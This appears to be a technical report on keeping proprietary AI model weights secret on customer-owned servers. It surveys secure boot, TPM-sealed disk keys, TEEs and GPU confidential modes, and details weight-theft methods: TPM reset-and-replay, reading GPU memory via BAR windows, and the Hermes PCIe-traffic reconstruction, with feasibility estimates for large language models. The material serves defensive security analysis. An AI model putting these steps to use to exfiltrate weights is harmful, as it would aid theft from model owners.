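# Protecting Proprietary Models on Customer-Owned Hardware: Trusted Execution Environments, Secure Boot and Encrypted Accelerator Links

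## How a model reaches the GPU in a customer's server

Protecting a proprietary AI model on customer-owned hardware means letting an organisation (the customer) run the model on a server it owns and houses, while preventing it from copying the model. A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers. Anyone who copies both can run the model elsewhere, so the company that holds the rights (the model owner) wants to keep the weights secret. The customer has administrator rights on the server and can open its case.

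The host side of such a server consists of the CPU (the general-purpose processor), the main memory, the disks and the system software. The accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit or GPU, does the neural-network arithmetic. The best-known protections for servers, such as signed start-up software, encrypted disks and isolated areas inside the CPU, were developed for the host. But the GPU is where the weights are used, and they reach it through links and memories that the customer can access.

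Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted weights, would avoid the problem. But it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference (running a trained model on new input), according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models inside protected hardware. The processor still has to multiply the actual values, so the weights exist in plaintext somewhere on the customer's machine.

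### Why model owners install models on customers' machines

A model owner who cared only about secrecy would keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet. Customers would have to send their data to those servers, and many cannot or will not work that way. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives patient records, market research and older in-house systems as examples of data that organisations keep outside the public cloud, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* points to rules on where healthcare and financial firms may keep their data. In its reference architecture for installing proprietary models on customers' premises, NVIDIA adds that heavy users want predictable costs and less dependence on services that charge by use. Such customers could keep their data on site by downloading a model with openly published weights,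 but they would have to do without the proprietary models.

The model owner earns licence income from customers it could not otherwise serve. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes AI companies that sell private models to firms, organisations and governments for an annual fee of, for example, a million dollars. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists current on-premises offers, including one from Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI.

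The fee also gives the customer a reason to steal the model. Zhu and colleagues observe that an insider who extracts it saves the customer the next year's payment. The machine is also already in the insider's building. A stolen copy may be worth more than the fee. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that a competitor can reuse a stolen model, adapt it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost, while the original company has paid for the training. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a paper on restricting what a copied model can do, notes that hardware protection no longer helps once a fully functional copy of a model on customer-managed infrastructure gets out.

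NVIDIA calls theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for model providers. NVIDIA sells the remedy, so its ranking deserves some caution. Still, Pattern Labs and Anthropic, itself a model owner, make a similar assumption in their threat model, where each party treats the others as possible attackers. The argument rests on motive and opportunity, and it does not require a dishonest company, because one dishonest employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, has the same access as the company.

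The model owner and the customer distrust each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties in a cloud data centre: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that runs the machines. On a customer-owned server, the customer is both data owner and service provider, so the model owner has no independent operator to rely on. The model owner also cannot simply monitor the machine remotely, because the customer chose a local installation partly to stop its data from leaving. NVIDIA's reference architecture therefore gives the customer control over inputs, outputs and logs, and the model owner control over the weights.

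### The path of the weights

A file of weights is large. Software often stores each weight in two bytes, so a model with 1.8 billion weights fills about 3.6 GB, an example from *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how language models start up. By the same arithmetic the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 GB. An H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, typically has 80 GB of memory, which makes 640 GB for a server with eight of them. Storing each weight in one byte would make the model fit, but only across several GPUs. On an ordinary server with an encrypted disk, the file passes through these places:

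| Place | State of the weights | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted | As long as the file stays installed |
| Main memory | Plaintext | During loading, and longer if the system keeps a copy |
| PCIe, the link from host to GPU | Plaintext | During loading, at every start |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | As long as the model is in service |
| NVLink, the link between GPUs | Plaintext | During loading, if the software passes weights from one GPU to another |

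The model owner encrypts the model file before delivery, so a thief who copies it from the disk cannot use it without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, however, that a thief might keep the copy until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

A serving program such as vLLM, which is open source and runs language models, reads the weights from disk one tensor at a time. A tensor is a block of numbers that belongs to one part of the network. Either the operating system or the serving program decrypts the weights as they load, and they first appear as plaintext in main memory. An ordinary server does not encrypt its main memory, so anyone who can inspect it can find the weights there.

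Copies of the weights can also remain in main memory after loading. Linux keeps recently read files in spare main memory to speed up the next read, and some operators use this deliberately. *DeepServe* (2025), for example, describes a large-scale serving system with a scheme for placing weights in main memory before anyone requests the model. If the operating system decrypts the weights, the cached file is plaintext. If the serving program decrypts them, the cache holds only the encrypted file, and the plaintext is in the program's own working memory.

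Next the weights cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and devices such as GPUs. This traffic is unencrypted unless a protected mode is on. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a host) can then leak it. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured complete start-up times of around 50 seconds for models below 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion and 300 seconds for models above 400 billion. Much of that time goes to work other than moving the weights. For one model of 30 billion weights, vLLM needed 107 seconds, of which 58 went to setting up the model and moving its weights.

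The transfer can be very short. *FlashBoot* (2026) measured a newer type of machine that replaces ordinary PCIe with a faster direct link between CPU and GPU. It puts the time to transfer one GPU's share of the model, 217 GB, at about 1.2 seconds, and finds that existing loading software leaves the link idle more than 97% of the time. The short transfer should not reassure the model owner much, though, because the weights cross the link again at every start. Yuan and colleagues list crashes, updates and changed settings as causes of restarts, and a customer can always switch the machine off and on.

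A data-centre GPU stores the weights it receives in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. Jain and colleagues explain that the GPU reads the weights from HBM for every pass through the network and never changes them, so the same values stay in the same place for as long as the service runs. Serving software also stores them in large contiguous blocks and in a predictable order, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory could work out where one layer ends and the next begins.

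Sources disagree on whether NVIDIA's newest GPUs encrypt HBM when their protected mode is on. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts HBM, and notes that no cloud provider then offered the B100 in its protected mode. Jain and colleagues write that Blackwell GPUs, like the earlier Hopper GPUs such as the H100, control who may read HBM but leave its contents in plaintext, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. Neither claim comes from a test of the memory, so a cautious model owner should assume that the contents of HBM are in plaintext.

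The loading software determines whether the weights also cross NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between GPUs. *PipeBoost* (2025) describes a loader that splits the model in main memory and sends each GPU a different part over PCIe. If every GPU receives all its weights this way, NVLink carries only the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange while computing. In Alibaba's serving system, described in *RTP-LLM* (2026), one process reads each file and broadcasts the tensors to the processes on the other accelerators, so the weights themselves travel between chips. The measurements in *FlashBoot* include a third kind of loader, which copies weights from a GPU that already runs the model to one that is about to. An administrator who can choose the loading software can therefore choose which links the weights cross.

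### The basic protections

*Secure boot* is a start-up process that runs only software signed with an accepted key. Each program checks the next one before handing over control, beginning with code the manufacturer fixed in the chip. Measured boot, a related process, records a fingerprint of each program so that someone can later check what ran.

*Disk encryption* keeps stored data unreadable to anyone without the key. A running system decrypts each file as it reads it, so programs and administrators on that system see the unencrypted data. Linux servers often use a disk encryption scheme called LUKS.

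A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, requires that outsiders be unable to see or alter the data in use there, or to alter the code. Its examples of outsiders include system administrators, the infrastructure's owner and anyone with physical access to the hardware, and the customer fits all three descriptions.

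In Intel's SGX technology, an *enclave* is a TEE around part of one program. The rest of the program and the operating system stay outside. But *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of TEE designs, calls every protected instance an enclave, whatever its size.

A *confidential VM* is a TEE around a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main examples. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CPU encrypts each confidential VM's private memory with that VM's own temporary key.

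*Attestation* is a signed report from the hardware that identifies the device and the software running on it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret attestation key, and a remote party compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Anyone who extracts the key can forge these reports.

With *key release*, the TEE receives the key that decrypts the weights only after attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline, the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report. A key service checks the report and encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so that only this TEE can recover it.

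With key release, the model owner can send an encrypted file to a machine it distrusts and decide later whether to unlock it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone else runs the key service and only software rules guard it, the owner can no longer be sure the weights are protected, because whoever runs the service could decrypt them. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the model provider keeps control of the keys. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in a position paper on confidential computing, also wants decryption tied to attestation, but finds that mature software for combining the two is still lacking.

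### Four levels of adversary

How well these protections work depends on how much effort the customer is willing to put into copying the weights. Four levels of effort cover the cases that matter. None of the protections stops a customer from using the model's answers to imitate it, for instance by training another model on them.

The *software administrator* (level 1) has full rights on the host and uses only software. This adversary controls the operating system, hypervisor and start-up settings, and can inspect memory, search disks and attach debugging tools. That is enough to steal the weights from an ordinary server, which holds them in plaintext in main memory. The higher levels matter when a TEE blocks the administrator's access to the weights.

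The *link tapper* (level 2) connects a device to a link between components and records the traffic. PCIe is the obvious target because it is a standard connector that people plug equipment into every day, and Zhu and colleagues recorded its traffic with a commercial test instrument. Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's protected GPU mode explicitly includes adversaries who watch or manipulate the traffic between CPU and GPU.

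The *memory attacker* (level 3) places an interposer, a device that can observe or alter signals, between the CPU and main memory. This attacker targets the memory where the TEE keeps its secrets, whereas a link tapper intercepts data that has left the TEE. Schneider and colleagues put both into one class, the "fabric adversary", who may touch anything outside the chip package. This report separates them because designers treat them differently. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes bus monitoring and memory extraction among the attacks that confidential computing should address. But *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many servers, assumes that whoever houses the machine will not probe the memory bus or swap memory modules. It cites recent attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, as evidence that current TEEs are vulnerable to adversaries with physical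 access.

On a customer-owned server, that assumption means trusting the party the protection is meant to keep out. It may be reasonable for a large cloud company, which has a reputation to lose and little use for one tenant's model.

An attacker with a *chip laboratory* (level 4) opens the package and probes the silicon or the HBM inside. Gu and colleagues place this outside the threat model of NVIDIA's protected mode. They explain that the attack is hard because modern GPUs pack many layers and dense connections together, and an attempt is likely to destroy the chip. Schneider and colleagues found no TEE design that defends against such an adversary, so the model owner relies on the attack's difficulty and price. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make attacks uneconomic or impractical, and it concedes that states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs and benefits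 differently. Most customers would weigh the cost of a laboratory against a licence fee. For models whose theft would be dangerous in itself, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which recommends TEEs with protection against physical attack because the thieves it considers include the most capable states.

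## What secure boot, disk encryption and CPU enclaves protect, judged from their design

Zhu and colleagues' study of model theft assumes that secure boot, full disk encryption and an SGX enclave all work and protect the model on the host, leaving only the PCIe link to the GPU open to the customer. If the customer can still copy the weights, better versions of the same protections would not help. Whether that is so depends on where each protection stops and who holds its keys.

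### Secure boot

Secure boot controls which software may start. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the usual sequence, which begins with certificates stored on the motherboard. Many manufacturers preload certificates from operating system vendors such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical. At power-on, the firmware (the machine's built-in start-up software) fetches the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and checks its signature against the certificates. If the check fails, the machine stops. The kernel, the core of the operating system, and its drivers must pass similar checks.

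All of this happens before the server loads any weights. Secure boot doesn't encrypt anything, and an administrator who logs in to a correctly signed system can still read its files and memory.

A signature shows who approved a program, so the value of secure boot depends on whose signatures the machine accepts. With the usual preloaded certificates, the customer can start any operating system signed under them, including an ordinary Linux with the customer as administrator. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) did this as a preliminary step in an attack, starting Linux from a USB stick by relying on a Microsoft service that signs bootloaders for other vendors. A server's owner can usually also add their own certificates in the firmware settings or turn secure boot off.

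To restrict the customer, the model owner would have to deliver a machine that accepts only the model owner's signature, gives the customer no administrator account and locks the firmware settings. A firmware password protects those settings poorly. Werling and colleagues point out that anyone who opens the case can clear the password on the motherboard, and that some firmware flaws let an attacker run code before the password prompt appears.

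### Measured boot and the disk key

Measured boot makes a change of software visible. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or a function inside the main processor, keeps the record in special registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them, by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function, which computes a fingerprint of its input, the measurement is the fingerprint of the next program or setting, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order.

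The TPM can also *seal* a disk key, releasing it only when the registers hold agreed values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, by default uses a register that records the secure boot settings, so the disk stays locked if a customer switches secure boot off. LUKS, which encrypts disks on Linux, has no such default, so the protection depends on which registers the installer chose.

On a machine that the model owner has locked in this way, the TPM holds the disk key and the customer never sees it. But the scheme relies on the registers returning to zero only when the whole machine restarts. On a laptop and a desktop, both with separate TPM chips, Werling and colleagues reset the TPM alone while their own Linux kept running. They then fed it the measurements that a legitimate start would have produced, and it released the disk key. The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access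 and at most $5 of equipment, and they report that it also works against LUKS. Bernhard Kauer discovered the weakness in 2004 in an earlier generation of TPMs.

Encrypting the connection between the TPM and CPU stops a microcontroller costing about $10 from recording the disk key on its way to the CPU. It does not prevent the reset attack, because after a reset the attacker's own system can open an encrypted session with the TPM like any other system. A reset also undermines remote checks. *TPMSpy* (2026), a study of measured boot, notes, drawing on several earlier attacks, that an attacker who resets the chip can build up false measurements that hide the intrusion. If a model owner asked such a machine for a report, the TPM would sign those false measurements with its genuine key.

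Werling and colleagues recommend adding a PIN and building future TPMs into the processor. A PIN protects a stolen laptop because the thief does not know it, but on a customer-owned server, the person who types the PIN works for the customer. The model owner could keep the PIN and send it over the network each time the server starts, but would then have to trust whatever software receives it.

A TPM inside the processor has no exposed connection that an attacker could reset or record, but it stores its encrypted state on a separate flash chip. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, placed a cheap interposer on the connection to that chip and restored old copies of the state, which erased the count of wrong PIN guesses. This allowed about 34 guesses a minute, which cut the worst-case search time for a six-digit BitLocker PIN from 19 years to 20 days, though a long random password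 would still be safe. They informed Intel, AMD, Microsoft and the flash chip makers, and none has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Researchers have also attacked AMD's built-in TPM by disturbing its supply voltage, and that attack works with or without a PIN.

These experiments used laptops and desktop machines, so their times and prices are only a rough guide for servers. They are still evidence against relying on a TPM alone when the adversary owns the machine and has years to attack it.

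### Disk encryption

Disk encryption protects files while they are not in use, and was originally designed for lost or stolen machines. If the customer's administrator types the password, the encryption hides nothing from the customer. If a TPM releases the key, the protection is as strong as the measured boot that controls its release. The model owner can also keep the key and send it over the network after the machine passes attestation.

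Wherever the key comes from, an administrator of the running system can simply copy the decrypted model file.

A confidential VM can keep the disk encryption key in memory that the host's administrator cannot read. Gu and colleagues describe how, to write to disk, the VM encrypts the data in its private memory, with LUKS for example, and copies the result to a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory that the disk can access. The administrator finds only encrypted data in the buffer and on the disk. This works because a disk only has to store and return the data, whereas a GPU has to calculate with it.

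### CPU enclaves and confidential VMs

Of the three protections, only the TEE was designed to keep data in use from the machine's administrator. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) explains that in Intel's SGX, the processor reserves part of main memory for enclaves and blocks all outside software, including the operating system, from accessing it. The processor also encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory chips, so someone who taps the memory bus records only encrypted data. The processor holds the memory key, and no person needs to know it.

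The customer can still switch the machine off or attack the processor itself, and researchers have extracted attestation keys through such attacks. Even an unbroken TEE protects only part of the machine. Gu and colleagues place the boundary of a confidential VM around the CPU and the VM's private memory. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that existing TEEs protected code and data on the processor but left accelerators open to the administrator.

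When a confidential VM runs a model on an ordinary GPU, it has to copy the weights to a staging buffer that the GPU can read, because the CPU bars devices from the VM's private memory. The VM would encrypt data before sending it to a disk, but an ordinary GPU cannot decrypt the weights, so they sit in the buffer in plaintext. The hypervisor can read them there before they reach the PCIe link.

### Why the weights leave the enclave in plaintext

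The argument against relying on host protections can be set out in five steps:

1. An ordinary GPU computes on plaintext weights.
2. It shares no secret key with the enclave.
3. The weights must therefore cross the link in plaintext.
4. The customer can observe the link or the GPU's memory.
5. So the customer can copy the weights, even if secure boot, disk encryption and the enclave all work perfectly.

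The conclusion does not depend on a flaw in any product. Few people would dispute that the GPU needs plaintext, and Gu and colleagues say so explicitly for code and data in GPU memory. The link is also not hard to observe. Nertney writes that PCIe analysers are common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips and test whether devices meet the standard. Zhu and colleagues had already recovered whole models from recorded PCIe traffic.

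A GPU can be programmed to decrypt weights, but the program needs the key, and if the key crosses the same link in plaintext, anyone recording the traffic gets it too. The enclave and the GPU program could instead agree on a key by a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which two parties derive a shared secret from messages that anyone may read. That would defeat a customer who only records the traffic. But the customer also controls the software between the two, and could pose as the GPU to the enclave. The enclave therefore needs proof that it is talking to a real GPU running the right program.

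A GPU with a secret identity key built in at the factory can give that proof. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, lists the lack of such a hardware foundation as a weakness of several proposed designs.

*SAGE* (2022) uses software-based attestation, in which a verifier gives the device a calculation and times the answer, so that altered code or an impostor device can be detected by its delay. Gu and colleagues note that the verifier in *SAGE* runs inside an SGX enclave. In principle, this method could create a shared key on an unmodified GPU, which challenges the premise that the GPU needs its own security hardware. But *SAGE* assumes that the verifier knows the exact hardware, including the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed. A customer who owns the server can install a faster card or change the clock speed, and might then produce a false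 answer in time. The method is therefore better suited to a rented machine with known hardware than to a machine in the adversary's own building.

### How an administrator reads an ordinary GPU's memory

The host can read an ordinary GPU's memory with software, so stealing a model may not require an engineer with an instrument to record a link.

PCIe devices appear to the CPU as ranges of memory addresses. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* calls these ranges BAR windows, after the base address registers that define them, and says the system can map them into the address space of the kernel or an ordinary program. According to Jang and colleagues, when software reads an address in such a window, the CPU detects that the address is not in main memory. The PCIe hardware routes the request to the device as a packet, and the device returns the contents.

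Microsoft's *Resizable BAR support*, a document for driver developers, describes a feature that enlarges the window so the CPU can access all of a separate GPU's memory. A smaller window only slows the copying, since the driver can point it at each part of the memory in turn.

The operating system usually contains the GPU driver, so whoever controls the system can also command the GPU. In Volos and colleagues' threat model, the adversary can read GPU memory directly through the address windows or connect a victim's GPU memory to a command channel that the adversary controls. They conclude that an attacker with administrator rights can easily recover the data even if the application runs inside a CPU enclave. Virtual machines do not solve the problem, because the hypervisor assigns virtual devices to them.

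So even the weakest adversary in the previous section's scheme, the software administrator, can steal the weights from an ordinary GPU. Protecting them requires the GPU to block outside reads of its memory, in addition to encryption on the PCIe link. NVIDIA's protected mode includes a firewall to block these reads.

Jang and colleagues designed HIX, which protects the GPU's address windows without changing the GPU. It moves the main functions of the driver into an enclave and prevents the operating system from changing the windows. HIX needs changes to the CPU and the PCIe hardware, and they tested it on an emulated machine. It stops the administrator, but its designers explicitly leave out physical attacks on the PCIe link and on GPU memory, so a customer with a PCIe analyser would still get the weights.

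Many graphics cards also expose their memory physically, because the memory chips sit beside the processor and connect to it by traces on the board. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) treats both this memory bus and PCIe as places to attach a probe, and infers a network's architecture from the recorded pattern of memory requests. Data-centre GPUs are much harder to probe because HBM sits inside the package. The survey of CPU-GPU systems also raises the possibility of a cold boot attack, in which an attacker makes the GPU's memory keep its contents through a reset, for instance by cooling it, and then runs software to read what is left.

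### Exceptions to the argument

If the model runs entirely on the CPU, the argument does not apply because nothing is transferred to a GPU. The weights can stay in the private memory of a confidential VM from decryption onwards. The drawback is speed, since GPUs make many such computations orders of magnitude faster, according to Zhu and colleagues. Volos and colleagues call the choice between a CPU enclave and an accelerator an undesirable trade-off. A model owner might accept the slower speed for a small model with few users. The weights are then as safe as the CPU's protection, which has its own weaknesses.

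Zhu and colleagues exclude GPUs that share a die (a single piece of silicon) with the CPU from their study. These GPUs have no PCIe link to tap, which removes the easiest place to record the weights. But sharing a die does not automatically put the GPU inside the enclave, and the two processors usually share main memory, so the hardware would still have to encrypt that memory and keep the administrator out of it.

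A shared die does not hide everything either. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson devices, small computers with a built-in GPU, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The attack works because the GPU computes a convolution, the basic operation of many image-recognition networks, as a series of partial sums, each of which leaks one or a few weights. An attacker can predict the partial sums for each guess at a weight and see which guess best fits the measurements. Horvath and colleagues attacked convolutional networks on small devices, which are very different from a language model with billions of weights on a server.

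The enclave can also scramble the weights before it releases them, and correct the GPU's results afterwards. The GPU then never handles the true weights, so the protection depends on whether the customer can undo the scrambling. In *CloakLM*, Jain and colleagues only rearrange the weights in memory, which is a weaker measure. They aim to make theft harder and do not claim secrecy. They also trust the host's operating system, which the adversary controls on a customer-owned server.

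### The general condition for protection

Protecting unscrambled weights therefore requires that every place where they exist in plaintext lie inside a boundary the model owner has checked by attestation, and that every link between such places carry them encrypted, with keys the customer does not have.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a sequence that would meet this requirement. After key release, the confidential VM decrypts the weights in its private memory and encrypts them again for the PCIe link. The GPU then decrypts them in a protected part of its memory. Red Hat also concludes that securing the model on the CPU is not enough and that the TEE has to extend to the GPU.

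Encryption and attestation depend on each other. An encrypted link is useless if the customer's own software is at the other end, so the VM must verify the GPU before sending it anything. The model owner must also check the software inside the protected boundary, because a serving program with an export command would let the customer copy the weights without breaking any encryption. With several GPUs, the same requirements apply to each one and to any NVLink connections that carry the weights. Jain and colleagues warn that one unprotected machine or accelerator breaks the chain of protection.

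Volos and colleagues showed in 2018 what a GPU would need to take part in trusted execution. In their design, Graviton, the GPU proves its identity, agrees on session keys with the CPU enclave and keeps the driver away from protected memory. They changed only components around the GPU's computing cores. They left the GPU's memory unencrypted, relying on the difficulty of opening the package to protect it.

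On a server with an ordinary GPU, the host protections leave the customer these openings:

| Protection | What it protects, and when | Who holds the key | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The choice of software, at start-up | Whoever controls the accepted certificates, usually the customer | Start another accepted system, or log in as administrator |
| Measured boot with a sealed disk key | The disk key, until the expected software starts | The TPM | Reset a separate TPM chip and replay the expected measurements |
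| Disk encryption | Stored files, until a running system reads them | The customer, the TPM or the model owner | Copy the decrypted file, unless a TEE holds the key |
| Enclave or confidential VM | Code and data in the CPU and its private memory, during use | The CPU | Copy the weights from the staging buffer, the PCIe link or GPU memory |

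## Experiments that read a model off an unencrypted PCIe link

The Hermes attack, which Zhu and colleagues posted in 2020 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, turns a recording of the traffic between a CPU and a GPU into a working copy of the model. Extracting the model is difficult because the recording consists of millions of small packets, most of them unrelated to the weights, in formats that NVIDIA does not publish.

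In the scenario Jain and colleagues describe, the host's protections all work, but an insider at the customer places an instrument between the host and the GPU to passively record the traffic. The insider knows nothing about the model beforehand, not even its architecture or software framework. The researchers point out that such an attack leaves no trace in the system's logs.

### How recorded traffic becomes a model

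The traffic lacks some of the information a thief needs. For example, it does not contain the type of each layer, because the CPU resolves that before it sends anything to the GPU. Packets also arrive out of order, and Zhu and colleagues found only 1 to 2% of them useful. When their oldest graphics card processed one image with a small model, about 1.08 million packets crossed the link, and around 20,000 of them were useful.

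The researchers filled the gaps by first running models they already knew on the same types of GPU and comparing the traffic with the output of NVIDIA's profiling tool, which records what the GPU is doing. They found that each type of layer uses its own small GPU programs. Most developers take these programs from standard libraries, so the same code appears whenever a model contains that type of layer. The code crosses the link before the GPU runs it, so a thief can use it to recognise the layer.

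This preparation produces a lookup table that links GPU programs to layer types. The table also records where a layer's settings, such as the size of its filters, appear in the command that starts the program. These positions differ between types of GPU, so a thief has to prepare for the type in the customer's server.

The theft itself requires recording the unknown model as it processes a single image. Software puts the packets in order, discards the irrelevant ones and looks up the layers. It then compares memory addresses and treats two layers as connected if one writes its output where the other reads its input.

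The weights cross the link unencrypted, but an attacker still has to work out which values belong to which layer. This is difficult because the link also carries input images and other data, the GPU often copies weights to a new address before using them, and software reuses addresses. Zhu and colleagues therefore started with a layer's calculation, identified the address it read, and traced the data at that address back to the transfer that delivered it.

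The method relies on every layer running on the GPU and on developers using the standard libraries. If the model owner wrote custom GPU programs, the lookup table would be less useful. The weights would still cross the link in plaintext, but the thief would need another way to work out how they are arranged.

### What the experiment recovered

Zhu and colleagues tested three NVIDIA consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti, each connected by PCIe 3.0. They recorded the traffic with a commercial PCIe analyser. They attacked three publicly available image classifiers, which they treated as unknown. The parameters in the table are the weights and biases. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its results.

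| Model | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy of the original and of every copy | Time to reconstruct, depending on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG16 | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

Accuracy was measured on 10,000 test images, so one additional error would have changed the figure by 0.01 percentage points. The attack copies the weights rather than estimating them, so there is little reason to expect the copies to differ from the originals. Equal accuracy does not prove that every weight is the same, though, since two different models can make the same number of mistakes. The copies also took about as long as the originals to process the test images.

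The reconstructed architectures differed from the originals in two harmless ways. They lacked dropout layers, which switch off random parts of a network during training and do nothing afterwards, and they listed some operations as separate layers where the originals combined them with others. Training settings such as the learning rate never cross the link during inference, so the thief does not get them, but the stolen model runs without them.

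At the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2020, Zhu and colleagues said they believed the technique would work on all existing GPUs and AI accelerators. The three cards they tested come from different generations, which supports the claim for NVIDIA's consumer products of that time. They did not test a data-centre GPU or another manufacturer's chip.

### Earlier attacks inferred the architecture

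Researchers had already used bus traffic to learn about neural networks, but they had recovered less. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a paper on preventing such leaks, describes an attack by Hua and colleagues that derives a network's structure from equations based on its memory access pattern and traffic volume. In *DeepSniffer* (2020), Hu, Liang and colleagues object that the attack assumes all of the network's data is visible on the memory bus. That assumption fails on a GPU, which keeps some data in on-chip caches.

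Hu and colleagues developed a method that recovers a model's architecture, but not its weights, from a GPU's activity. The observer sees when the GPU starts and finishes each program, how much data it reads and writes, and at which addresses. The observer does not see the data, so the attack would also work if the data were encrypted.

The 2019 version of the work, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, compares the method to speech recognition, where the rest of a sentence often helps identify a misheard word. A single GPU program is hard to assign to a layer, and about 30% of guesses based only on its own timing and memory use are wrong. But developers arrange layers in familiar orders, and a model trained on 8,500 randomly generated networks learned to use that context. Its error was 2% for VGG16, 4% for ResNet-34 and about 13% for a large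 NASNet, which has a more complicated structure. Error here is the share of layers that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the predicted sequence.

In these experiments, the researchers collected measurements with NVIDIA's profiling tool on a K40 GPU instead of tapping a bus, and assumed that a probe would deliver the same kinds of data. Zhu and colleagues recorded traffic on a real link, so their experiment is stronger evidence of what a customer can do.

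A stolen architecture can help an attacker fool the original model. Hu and colleagues used one to create adversarial images, which contain small changes that make a network misclassify them. An attacker usually prepares such images on a substitute model and hopes that they also fool the real one. This worked in 14.6% to 25.5% of cases with substitutes from unrelated families of networks, 43% with substitutes from the right family and 75.9% with the extracted architecture. The architecture alone is of little use to a thief who wants to avoid a licence fee, because the thief would still have to pay to train the model.

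### Whether the attack carries over to large language models

The models in the Hermes experiments were small by current standards. A language model with 70 billion weights has more than 4,600 times as many as VGG16, one of the models tested. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 140 GB, while the analyser's buffer held 8 GB, or 4 GB for each direction.

Zhu and colleagues already met this limit with a much smaller model. A version of VGG16 trained on the ImageNet photo collection takes up about 500 MB, but the traffic to the GPU slightly exceeded 4 GB because PCIe and the GPU add so much data of their own. They pointed to a more powerful analyser with up to 64 GB of memory, which is less than half of what the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need.

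They also suggested recording the model in pieces. The thief would run it repeatedly, start recording a little later each time, and join the overlapping parts. They did not test this, and they note that it requires precise timing and a way to recover layers without data from the ones skipped.

If those problems can be solved, the number of runs is not a major obstacle. A thief with a 4 GB buffer would need at least 35 recordings to cover 140 GB. Yuan and colleagues measured start-up times of about 160 seconds for models of this size, so 35 starts would take just over an hour and a half. If the overhead were eightfold, as it was for the ImageNet model, the thief would need about 280 starts, which would take about half a day. The true overhead is probably lower, because much of it does not grow with the model. VGG16 has nearly 28 times as many parameters as the MNIST model but produced only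 13% more packets on the RTX 2080 Ti.

The analysis would take longer than in the original experiments but would still be feasible. Zhu and colleagues needed roughly four minutes per million packets. A packet carries at most 512 bytes, so 140 GB fills at least 270 million packets, which would take about 18 hours at that rate. Even several times that would be short compared with a one-year licence.

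Faster links are harder to record. On a server with PCIe 4.0, Jain and colleagues measured a peak of 6 GB per second while the weights were loading, which would fill a 4 GB buffer in 0.7 seconds. The link's maximum is 32 GB per second in each direction. The analyser must also support the newer standard. A customer can overcome these limits by buying or renting a better instrument, and the model owner cannot verify which instrument the customer has, so it would be unwise to rely on the model's size for protection.

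Some thieves need only a small part of the weights. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions, gives the example of a company that adapts an openly published model with LoRA, which changes only a small subset of the weights. Anyone can download the rest. The same point applies to attacks on PCIe. If the serving software loads the company's changes as a separate file, they might fit into the buffer that the full model overflows.

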